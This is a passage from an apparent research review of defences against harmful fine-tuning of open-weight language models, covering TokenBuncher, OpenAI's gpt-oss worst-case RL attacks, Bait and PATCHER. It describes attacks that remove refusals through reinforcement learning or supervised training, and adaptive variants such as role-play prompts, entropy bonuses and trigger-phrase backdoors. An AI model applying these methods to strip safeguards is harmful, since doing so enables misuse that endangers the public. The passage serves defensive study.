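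The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is harmful or a refusal, so a model could earn a high reward by giving the same harmful answer every time. TokenBuncher relies on the model already preferring to refuse, and makes that preference hard to change. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with weaker refusals, are consistent with this. TokenBuncher lowered its StrongREJECT harmful score from 37% to 12%. A GRPO attack then raised the undefended model's score to 70% but left the defended model's at 12%, so about one in eight of the defended model's answers was still harmful.

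Although TokenBuncher uses RL, it doesn't simulate an RL attacker. The defender never rewards harmful answers, needs no reward model, and never trains an attacked copy of the model, so there is no inner loop. Training takes 200 steps with 32 prompts and four rollouts per prompt, or 25,600 rollouts, while TAR runs 48,000 steps of simulated attack. But because TokenBuncher's training never measures what an attack would do to the model, weaknesses can only be found afterwards.

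### The Token Noiser

Lowering entropy makes harmful tokens rare without changing their order. Suppose that, at the start of an answer, a refusal token has a probability of 0.999 and a compliant token such as "Sure" has 0.0008, which is most of the remainder. If an attacker lowers the refusal token's probability enough, "Sure" becomes the most likely token. In the models that Feng and colleagues trained by directly minimising entropy, the unlikely tokens kept their relative probabilities and rose together after a few steps of attack.

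The second part of TokenBuncher, the Token Noiser, scrambles this order. At each position in an answer to a harmful prompt, it takes the expected token y* and gives every other token in the vocabulary a random weight between 0 and 1. Dividing by the total turns these into weights w(y) that sum to 1. The loss, summed over positions, is in effect

L_TN = −(1 − λ) · log p(y*) − λ · Σ w(y) · log p(y)

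where the second sum runs over every token except y*. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the expected token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 is scattered at random. An attacker who lowers the refusal token then raises thousands of arbitrary tokens, and the model writes gibberish.

The two parts of the method conflict, because one lowers entropy and the other adds noise that raises it. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model that matched the noisy target exactly would have an entropy of about 1.5 at every position, which is far from predictable. Yet the defended models' refusals read normally, so either the noise stayed well below its target or sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens hid it in the tests. The entropy theorem can't explain the whole defence, because random tokens raise entropy but lead to answers that no attacker would want to reward.

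For the first 25 of the 200 steps, training uses only the entropy reward. After that, it alternates between the entropy reward and the Token Noiser. The batches also include harmless prompts, to keep the stock refusals from spreading to ordinary requests. On these prompts, training rewards only staying close to the original model and adds no noise.

Feng and colleagues tested TokenBuncher on Qwen 7B with and without the noise, against two attacks. One was ordinary GRPO, and the other targeted the defence by adding the model's entropy to the attacker's reward so that the model would explore more. The table gives results after the attacks, in percent.

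| Attack | Token Noiser | StrongREJECT harmful score | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 2.2 | 89.0 | 57.2 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.3 | 68.8 | 45.1 | 8.0 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | No | 71.9 | 87.8 | 56.7 | 39.2 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | Yes | 1.6 | 58.4 | 44.8 | 6.6 |

Without the Token Noiser's noise, an attacker can restore exploration and remove the refusals with almost no loss of general ability. The noise causes the same attack to leave the model refusing or incoherent and much worse at mathematics. The Token Noiser is what Zloczower and colleagues would call a self-destruction defence, and it seems to work.

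The WMDP-evil column shows another limit of the entropy reward. After ordinary GRPO, the model without noise refused nearly every open-ended harmful request but still got 46.7% on the malicious multiple-choice questions, which need only a one-letter answer. The model with noise scored 8%, which is well below chance and so probably reflects refusals and unusable answers more than lost knowledge.

### Results against four algorithms

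The main experiment used the same three models and four RL algorithms as the tests of RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and SEAM, with 100 attack steps. The table gives harmful scores, in percent, for the models defended with TokenBuncher.

| Model | Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | StrongREJECT | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
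| Qwen 7B | HarmBench | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| | StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Ministral 8B | HarmBench | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | StrongREJECT | 0.64 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The paper's text reports an average harmful score of 0.28% after an attack, but these 24 scores average 0.60%. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because even the highest score, 1.92%, is only six harmful answers to 313 requests. The same attacks on undefended models produced an average StrongREJECT score of 77.9%. The defence also worked on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where the StrongREJECT score after GRPO was 0.3%.

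REINFORCE++ failed too, although it doesn't depend on differences within a group. If almost every answer to every harmful prompt is a refusal, comparing answers across prompts doesn't help the attacker much either.

Before the attacks, none of the three defended models gave a harmful answer to any of the 713 requests in the two benchmarks. CTRAP and Booster also scored close to zero at that stage, so the scores after the attacks are much stronger evidence.

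The attacker's prompts were new to the defended models, but they came from the same public collection as the defender's. The main results therefore provide little evidence about attackers who phrase their requests differently.

### Performance and training on harmless tasks

TokenBuncher reduces general ability much less than the four older defences do. On GSM8K, Qwen 3B scored 81.0% without a defence, 82.8% with TokenBuncher and 57.6% with Booster. TokenBuncher lowered Qwen 7B's score from 89.4% to 87.6% and Ministral's from 73% to 72%. The largest loss on the harder MATH test was 2.6 points, on Qwen 3B, and MMLU-Pro scores changed by less than two points.

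A defence that lowers entropy might also make a model repetitive in harmless writing. To check, Feng and colleagues measured the defended Qwen 7B's entropy on prompts from a test of creative thinking. The distribution was close to the original model's, so the drop in entropy seems largely confined to harmful prompts.

They then trained the defended Qwen 3B on GSM8K with ordinary RL. Its accuracy rose steadily, with no large gap between its learning curve and the undefended model's. In an earlier version of the paper, SFT on a number puzzle also worked about as well as usual. Rosati and colleagues call this property trainability, and defences are rarely tested for it with RL. The safeguard survived both kinds of harmless training, with StrongREJECT scores staying below 1% when an RL attack followed.

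### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Besides the entropy bonus, Feng and colleagues tried several ways around the defence. The simplest was to train for longer. They attacked Qwen 7B for 200 and then 500 steps instead of 100, and the harmful scores stayed very low. The attack had stopped making progress after about 80 steps. This is better evidence than Cao's 200-step runs, in which two of the defended models were still drifting upwards at the end.

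Larger groups made no difference either, but this test didn't increase the attacker's total exploration. Because memory was limited, Feng and colleagues used fewer prompts whenever they increased the number of rollouts per prompt, which kept the total number of rollouts per step the same. If one rollout in 10,000 complies, an attacker needs about 10,000 rollouts to find one that does, however they are grouped. An attacker with more hardware could draw ten or a hundred times as many rollouts, and a defence that relies on compliance being rare most needs to be tested against that attacker.

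In another test, nine tenths of the attacker's training data was harmless mathematics, and the StrongREJECT score was 0%. The mathematics might help the attacker by keeping the model competent, but RL still had to find useful differences among the answers to the harmful tenth. By Razin and colleagues' reasoning about Adam, mixing may hurt the attacker, because the strong gradients from the mathematics would outweigh the weak ones from the harmful data. Feng and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor by rewarding compliance only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and that attack reached 0.6%.

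Changing the style of the requests worked better. Feng and colleagues took the attacker's prompts from a different benchmark and sorted them by how much they differed from the defender's data. Plain questions and questions with slang, misspellings or unusual dialects did not break the defence, but requests that used role-play or invented scenarios raised harmful scores to about 14%.

That is far below what RL achieves on an undefended model, but it shows that low entropy on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee low entropy on another. Feng and colleagues fixed the weakness by adding a tenth of the role-play data to the defender's training set and training for another 100 steps. Since the attacker used the same data, the fix shows that a defender can cover a style of request once they know about it, but another unfamiliar style could still work. Tamirisa and colleagues faced the same difficulty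 when they patched TAR against the two-stage attack. Feng and colleagues reply that large developers can train on much broader data, which is reasonable, but it's unclear how broad the data would need to be.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

A short stage of SFT can give RL the varied rewards it needs, as Razin and colleagues found on harmless tasks. The earlier version of Feng and colleagues' paper reported that a Qwen 3B model with both RepNoise and TokenBuncher withstood SFT followed by RL, with a StrongREJECT harmful score of 1.6%. But SFT alone produced a score of only 0.6% on the same model, so RL began with a model that still refused nearly everything.

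In a harder test, included in the later version, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on harmful answers for up to 2,000 steps, saved copies along the way, and attacked each copy with 100 steps of RL. This recovered harmful behaviour, but the model's average score on GSM8K and MATH fell at the same time, so the attacker got either a model that mostly refused or one that had lost much of its ability.

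They then strengthened the defence by training the TokenBuncher model for another 500 steps with the part of SEAM that makes the harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other. After that, even a very small amount of harmful SFT substantially reduced the model's ability. The attacker could reach the harmful score of an undefended model after RL only by accepting a severe loss of ability.

It is hard to tell how much of this penalty comes from the defence, because the experiment compares against an undefended model that went through RL alone, without the supervised stage. SFT alone had already damaged the undefended Qwen models in the earlier comparison with RL. Running both stages on an undefended model would separate the two causes. Feng and colleagues also chose a small batch size for the supervised stage because larger batches damaged the model too quickly to show the trade-off. The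 penalty therefore depends on how the attacker trains, and a real attacker would look for better answers to train on and settings that do less damage.

SEAM also protects only against further training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got models protected by SEAM or TAR to comply without any fine-tuning. They did not test TokenBuncher.

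Feng and colleagues say that the method is not a "silver bullet" and that an attacker can still get harmful answers, though the model loses some ability. This is weak resistance in Rosati and colleagues' sense, except that the attack degrades the model as well as requiring computation.

### Independent evidence

All the results for TokenBuncher come from the team that designed it, and no other team appears to have published a replication or a successful attack. Independent tests matter because TAR's first results also looked strong until Qi and colleagues reran its attacks with different random seeds.

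Later work on RL attackers has mostly taken a different approach. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) call defences against harmful RL on agents underexplored and propose one for companies that train models for customers. The customer supplies the prompts and rewards, and the company runs the training. The company mixes some openly harmful answers into the model's own rollouts. If the customer's reward function scores these higher on average, the company reverses the sign of the rewards, so training pushes the model away from harmful answers. The main experiments compare Bait only with no defence. Like Antibody, Bait works only while the company runs the training.

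### Hazardous knowledge and neutral questions

Most tests of TokenBuncher measure whether the model still refuses. The earlier version of the paper also tests an attacker who wants to add knowledge to the model. This attacker trained Qwen 7B on harmful requests and four fifths of the original WMDP questions in one subject. A learned judge graded the answers to the requests, and an automatic check graded the multiple-choice answers, which made their reward verifiable. The table gives percent accuracy on the remaining fifth of the questions.

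| Subject | Undefended, before attack | Undefended, after attack | TokenBuncher without noise, after attack | TokenBuncher, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73.3 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 65.6 |
| Chemistry | 52.3 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 48.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 50.3 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 55.7 |

Under TokenBuncher, the attack left cybersecurity accuracy 5 points above the undefended model's starting score. This is about a third of the gain without a defence, though Feng and colleagues describe the gains under TokenBuncher as marginal or negative. When TokenBuncher lowered entropy but added no noise, the attack raised cybersecurity accuracy by 12 points and chemistry accuracy by 7, so lowering entropy does little by itself to stop a model from learning.

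It is surprising that the defence helped here at all, because the original WMDP questions use neutral language and TokenBuncher changes the model's behaviour on harmful prompts. Most likely, the attacker also trained on harmful requests in the same run. Those requests would trigger the Token Noiser, and the damage would spread to the model's other abilities, as it did to GSM8K in the test with and without noise.

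An attacker who only wants the knowledge could train on neutral technical questions with automatically checked answers instead of harmful requests. For the model, this is much like training on GSM8K, which TokenBuncher deliberately allows. Feng and colleagues did not test this attack, but their result on harmless training suggests that the defence would do little to stop it.

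## gpt-oss: training an open model on tasks with verifiable rewards

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers attacked the model to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Feng and colleagues mainly used RL to remove refusals, but OpenAI also used it to make the model better at biology and hacking.

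The model had ordinary refusal training but no defence like TAR or TokenBuncher. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The study therefore shows what an RL attacker can gain from a strong open model, and gives some evidence on whether filtering the data helped.

### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Wallace and colleagues argue that you can't learn much about a retrained model from how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts, which is what developers of earlier open models had usually reported. They assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role with the same RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

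One part of the attack rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Huang and colleagues did much the same to the smaller gpt-oss-20b through Tinker, a commercial training service, raising its harmful score on HarmBench from 0.25% to 79.2%. They report that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

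The other part trained the model on tasks. In biology, it learned to use a web browser while answering questions from public and internal collections. Wallace and colleagues added artificial examples to improve its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the model worked in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. These are hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, so a program can check the answer. The training system blocked websites that published solutions.

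They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### Biology: compliance and browsing

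The biology training raised scores substantially. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model passed the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The trained model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, the hardest skill, even though its training included examples targeting that skill.

The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

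Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, neither of which requires the model to have learned much biology. Browsing makes defense harder because the model can look up facts that aren't in its weights.

### Cybersecurity: little left to gain

The cybersecurity attack is a cleaner test of whether verifiable rewards can build an ability, because gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so any gain couldn't have come from removing refusals. Training slightly improved its score on professional-level challenges it hadn't seen, but the change was within the margin of error. All versions of the model scored at or below o3's level.

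Wallace and colleagues also tested models on five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model had to chain several steps into an attack. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools and gave up too early on approaches that were working, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. It didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

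Wallace and colleagues think the gain was small because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent. Golubev and colleagues' much larger gain from RL is consistent with this explanation, because they started from an older model that often failed to format its commands correctly. An attacker probably gains most from RL when the developer has done little of it. Golubev and colleagues also used more than 25 times as many tasks, which may have contributed to their larger gain.

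Other methods did no better. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 gave no improvement, and none of the additional methods added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also estimated, from a fitted curve, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They note that that many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

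### What OpenAI concluded about release

According to OpenAI's model card, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the attacked model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open models, but would not substantially advance it. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

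The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues attacked only their own model, and DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 might also have improved with the same training. However, the researchers acknowledge that their data was limited and their tools simple, so a better attack might have achieved more. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds, since a series of small gains could eventually take open models past the High level.

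METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High capability level. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the attacked model came to reaching them.

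In its review, METR also did not assess what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained the model for its own work and published the new weights. A later attacker could then start from a more capable model without paying for that training.

### Tests by later developers

The closest published equivalent from 2026 appears to be the American company Thinking Machines' test of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks that included dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

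Thinking Machines' study of what it calls "worst-case capabilities" is a weaker test than OpenAI's, because it reports removing the models' refusals but no training to make them better at dangerous tasks. So it measures what the models could already do without refusals, and leaves out anything an attacker could add by training them. Thinking Machines doesn't state whether it used supervised fine-tuning or RL.

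OpenAI's comparison with o3 has also quickly become outdated. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High.

Open models have also improved since then. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed a simulated network attack in government tests. However, it failed to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on that benchmark alone. The simulated attack probably differs from OpenAI's cyber ranges, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the 0% scores from 2025 may no longer describe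 open models.

### How the success rate limits exploration

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO gets a signal only from groups that contain both successes and failures. For G rollouts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table shows how often a group of 16 rollouts is mixed and how many rollouts the attacker has to generate, on average, to get a mixed group.

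| Success rate p | Groups that give a signal | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | about 10,000 |

When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is about G · p, so the attacker needs about 1/p rollouts to get one mixed group, whatever the group size. A defence that makes success ten times rarer therefore means the start of training takes about ten times as many rollouts. That could be a serious obstacle on long agent tasks, where each rollout takes a lot of compute. But learning becomes impossible only when p is so close to zero that the attacker can't run enough rollouts to get a success.

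Some tasks can also be easy to learn from even when the average success rate is low. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts at a set of 1,000 tasks. If every task has that success rate, only 1.6% of groups give a signal. But if the model succeeds 10% of the time on ten tasks and never on the other 990, the attacker can train on those ten and get a signal from 81% of groups. To prevent this, the defender would have to suppress success on every task the attacker could start from, including easier versions of the dangerous ones.

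A score of zero doesn't show that p is zero. A model with a 1% success rate will fail 60 attempts in a row about 55% of the time, but RL could still learn from its rare successes. The cyber-range result is therefore weak evidence that RL would have failed there, especially since the models had some success with hints.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Suppressing an ability helps a defender less if RL can rebuild it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RL with verifiable rewards mostly brings out what a model can already do. In its experiments, the original models could already produce the reasoning that they used after RL. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could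 add new ways of reasoning.

The results in *DeepSeekMath* suggest the same. Golubev and colleagues' software agent is a possible counterexample, because RL raised the share of problems it solved at least once in ten tries, but ten tries are too few to tell whether RL gave it a new ability. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 20%, the chance of solving it within ten tries rises from 18% to 89%. That looks like a new ability, although the original model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 500 tries.

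*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier tasks and moving on to harder ones. The arithmetic above suggests why a curriculum could matter. At a success rate of 0.01%, an attacker needs about 10,000 rollouts to get one mixed group. If practice on easier tasks raises the rate to 1%, the attacker needs only about 108. RL that starts directly on the hard task might produce no successes within the same budget, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the ability was out of reach.

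Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so in principle it could produce any answer before RL. In practice, a defender needs to know whether an attacker has the resources to find the successful answers and train the model to produce them often.

Greater reliability can also turn a useless agent into a useful one. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes the task in 82%. RL might achieve this without teaching the model any new steps. Wallace and colleagues saw gpt-oss fail in ways that better reliability would fix, such as giving up too soon. But their own training barely improved its scores, so RL doesn't guarantee this improvement.

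### Suppressing an ability before release

If RL mainly amplifies existing abilities, a defender could make an RL attack much harder by removing the knowledge that a dangerous task requires. OpenAI's partial filtering of biology data offers little evidence that this works. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. After both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology.

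Halving a dataset is mild filtering, though. If 100 documents contain a fact, about 50 will remain, which may be enough for the model to learn it. Stricter filtering has shown more promise. Thinking Machines cites work, including *Deep Ignorance*, in which removing whole documents lowered scores on dangerous subjects and left unrelated abilities intact. The company suggests that filtering suits biology because much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model can't easily work out by reasoning.

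Filtering may be less effective in models trained on DNA and protein sequences than in language models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research in which harmful knowledge could persist in these biological models after filtering, and researchers could recover it with common techniques. The result may not carry over to language models because they learn from written explanations.

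Filtering training data seems less likely to prevent a model from becoming a capable agent. Planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes are useful in almost every task, and no small set of documents teaches them. Developers of open models also train these skills deliberately, because customers want them. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes two American open-weight models, released a day apart in October 2026, whose developers both publish scores on a test of agent tasks. An attacker who downloads such a model already has most of the ability that a defender would want to suppress.

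Even if a developer held back an ability, an attacker could distil it from a stronger model and then use RL to make it reliable, rather than relying on RL alone. Distillation didn't help with gpt-oss, but that model had already had extensive agent training.

### The same tasks serve attackers and ordinary users

TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization work by treating harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. This helps when the attacker trains on harmful requests, which a defender can collect and label, but not when the training data looks legitimate. For example, students solve capture-the-flag challenges to learn security, and a model that gets better at them may become more useful to both attackers and defenders. Wallace and colleagues also point out that a dangerous ability could be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work.

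SEAM, for example, relies on the harmful and harmless gradients opposing each other. If the attacker and an ordinary user train on the same tasks with the same reward, their gradients are the same vector g, and the dot product is g · g = ‖g‖², which can't be negative. No setting of the defence can make training harmful for one and harmless for the other unless their tasks differ in a way the defence can detect.

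A defender could instead block RL on all agent tasks, but that would remove one of the main reasons to release the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts fine-tuning for specialised professional work and for languages with little training data among the benefits of open models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines was focusing on customisation rather than on beating competitors on benchmarks, and offered fine-tuning of Inkling at launch. Reflection AI went further with its open model Beam and also published the recipes for its later stages of training, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026).

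A broad block would also prevent some uses that improve security. Thinking Machines notes that the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The team could not have used a model with a defence that stopped it from learning to find flaws. TokenBuncher avoids this conflict by allowing harmless RL, as its GSM8K test showed, but it probably also lets attackers train on ordinary security exercises.

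Bait works only while a company runs the training, and it uses the reward instead of the prompts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model could still learn harmless agent tasks with Bait in place. But a program that only checks whether a solver found the hidden string would give Bait's openly harmful answers no reward, so Bait would presumably let the training continue.

Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a stage before open release. Customers can train a model with their own data while the company watches for misuse and can withdraw access. The company can judge customers by who they are and what they do with the model, which isn't possible with a safeguard stored in the weights. The protection ends if the company later publishes the weights.

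Wallace and colleagues end by calling for methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and cite TAR and Booster among existing attempts. No published defence appears to have been tested against an RL attacker who builds an agent's abilities through tasks with verifiable rewards, although this literature is growing quickly and such a test may exist. The closest test is TokenBuncher's, which used multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, but its attacker also trained on harmful requests. A proper test would use only neutral tasks and measure, after the same amount of RL, how much the model improved at the tasks the defender wants to block and how much it could still improve at related tasks that ordinary users need.

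## PATCHER: reusing a simulated attack to save computation

TAR runs a new simulated attack before every update to the defended model, which would take an especially large amount of computation if the simulated attacker used RL. PATCHER, published in June 2026, reuses each simulated attack for a thousand updates. It was designed for SFT attackers, but its defence stage doesn't depend on how the attacker trained the model.

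### One attack, a thousand updates

PATCHER starts from a model that follows instructions but has had no refusal training. It then repeats this cycle 15 times:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract θ from the attacked weights. The difference is the attack vector δ.
3. Return to θ and train it on refusals for k = 1,000 steps, keeping δ fixed.
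4. Discard δ and attack the updated model.

In step 3, the defender minimises

L_def(θ) = (1 − α) · L_safe(θ) + α · L_safe(θ + δ)

L_safe is the loss on refusals to harmful prompts. The first term trains the model to refuse, and the second trains it to keep refusing when δ is added to its weights. With α at 0.5, refusal losses of 0.2 without δ and 1.8 with it give an L_def of 1.0. Raising α made the model more resistant, but at α = 1 training became unstable and could make the model's answers incoherent.

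The whole run takes 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 updates, or 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with 64 for TAR.

Reusing a vector makes sense only if the protection carries over to later attacks, which it seems to do. The refusal loss rose more slowly in later cycles, even though each new simulated attack used fresh random batches. The attacked model's loss on harmful answers also stayed higher than after plain refusal training, although PATCHER's defence loss doesn't include harmful answers.

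### What the two propositions say

PATCHER treats δ as a constant, so its gradient is a first-order approximation like TAR's. Its developers prove two limits on the relative error σ, the distance between the estimated and exact gradients divided by the length of the exact gradient.

The first proposition concerns the length of the simulated attack:

σ ≤ η · [ M_h · T_test + M_s · G · (T_test − T_train) ] + O(η²)

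Here η is the learning rate, T_train is the number of simulated attack steps, and T_test is the number the real attacker will run. M_h and M_s limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful loss and the refusal loss change as the weights move. G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the refusal gradient, and O(η²) stands for terms that are negligible at small learning rates.

A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when T_train equals T_test. The first term remains because the approximation leaves out the effect of the starting weights on the attack. Suppose η · M_h is 0.00005, η · M_s · G is 0.0001, and the real attack lasts 2,000 steps. Without the small terms, the limit is 29.5% with 50 simulated steps, 27% with 300, and 10% with 2,000.

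In the experiments, resistance improved quickly between 50 and 300 simulated steps and then levelled off. The proposition predicts the improvement but not the levelling off, since its bound falls by the same amount with every added step. The PATCHER paper suggests that longer simulated attacks stop helping because the real attacker's data differs from the defender's.

The second proposition concerns reuse. It compares the recorded vector with a fresh attack of the same length T, after k defence updates:

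σ ≤ B + η² · M_h · M_s · T · k + O(η³), where B = (1 − η · M_h)^(−T) − 1

B is roughly η · M_h · T and doesn't depend on k. Reuse adds only a second-order term in η, because the defence updates move the starting weights a little and this changes the attack vector by even less. If η · M_h and η · M_s are both 0.00005 and T is 300, B is about 1.5%, and a thousand defence updates add less than 0.1 percentage points.

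Reuse weakened the defense more noticeably in practice. After a real attack, the success rate on AdvBench was 8.8% with k at 200, 11.0% at 500 and 18.2% at 1,000. PATCHER can therefore do better than in the main results, which use k = 1,000, but k = 200 needs five times as many simulated attacks for the same number of updates. Both proofs also assume plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, so the propositions are better read as reasons for the design than as guarantees.

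### Running the attack and defence in parallel

In the parallel version, one process attacks recent copies of the model while another trains the defence. The training process publishes its weights every 1,000 steps and regularly checks for a new attacked model. It never waits for an attack to finish, but the vectors it uses are slightly out of date.

On the smallest test model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain refusal training took 1 hour, TAR 2.5 hours and Booster 3.3 hours. PATCHER took 2.25 hours when run sequentially and 1.55 hours in parallel, which is 31% less. The parallel version raised total memory use from 44 GB to 91 GB because its two processes run on separate graphics processors.

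The parallel version therefore saves time but not necessarily computation. If each process occupied one processor throughout, the run would use 3.1 processor-hours instead of 2.25. The parallel version protected the model nearly as well on AdvBench, where attack success was 19.0% instead of 18.2%, but less well on the BeaverTails benchmark, where it was 26.1% instead of 18.1%.

### Results against supervised attacks

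The main test used 2,000 steps of full-parameter SFT on data that was one-fifth harmful and four-fifths school mathematics. The harmful answers came from a different part of the public collection used in the simulated attacks. A language model, Qwen3-Max, scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain refusal training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
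|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AdvBench | 56.0 | 57.4 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| | BeaverTails | 38.8 | 43.4 | 79.6 | 18.1 |
| | HEx-PHI | 58.6 | 63.9 | 93.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvBench | 56.2 | 52.0 | 92.4 | 33.1 |
| | BeaverTails | 39.7 | 44.9 | 78.0 | 20.4 |
| | HEx-PHI | 67.2 | 63.3 | 94.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama3-8B | AdvBench | 90.7 | 88.4 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| | BeaverTails | 48.3 | 49.1 | 64.8 | 26.0 |
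| | HEx-PHI | 91.3 | 93.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 |

Compared with plain refusal training, PATCHER cut AdvBench attack success by about two thirds on the smallest model and by about 40% on the other two. The larger models come from different families or generations, so size may not explain the weaker effect. On Llama3-8B, the attacker still succeeded on more than half of the AdvBench requests.

Attacks that used harmful answers from other collections were harder to resist. After an attack with one of these collections, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with plain refusal training. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

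The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. PATCHER's developers had four other models score the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The next table gives the average success rate over the three benchmarks.

| Judge | Plain refusal training | PATCHER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 20.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 16.9 | 22% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 15.7 | 27% |
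| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 10.2 | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 26% |

PATCHER does better under every judge, but its advantage under the other four is less than half as large as under Qwen3-Max. A human check gives some support to Qwen3-Max, which marked 139 of 650 sampled responses as harmful, while a student who labelled the same responses marked 137. But the two often disagreed about which responses were harmful, and the totals aren't broken down by defence, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen3-Max was equally strict with both models.

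### Whether TAR got a fair test

On the two Qwen models, TAR did far worse than plain refusal training. Judging by the settings, there may be an explanation other than TAR making the models easier to attack.

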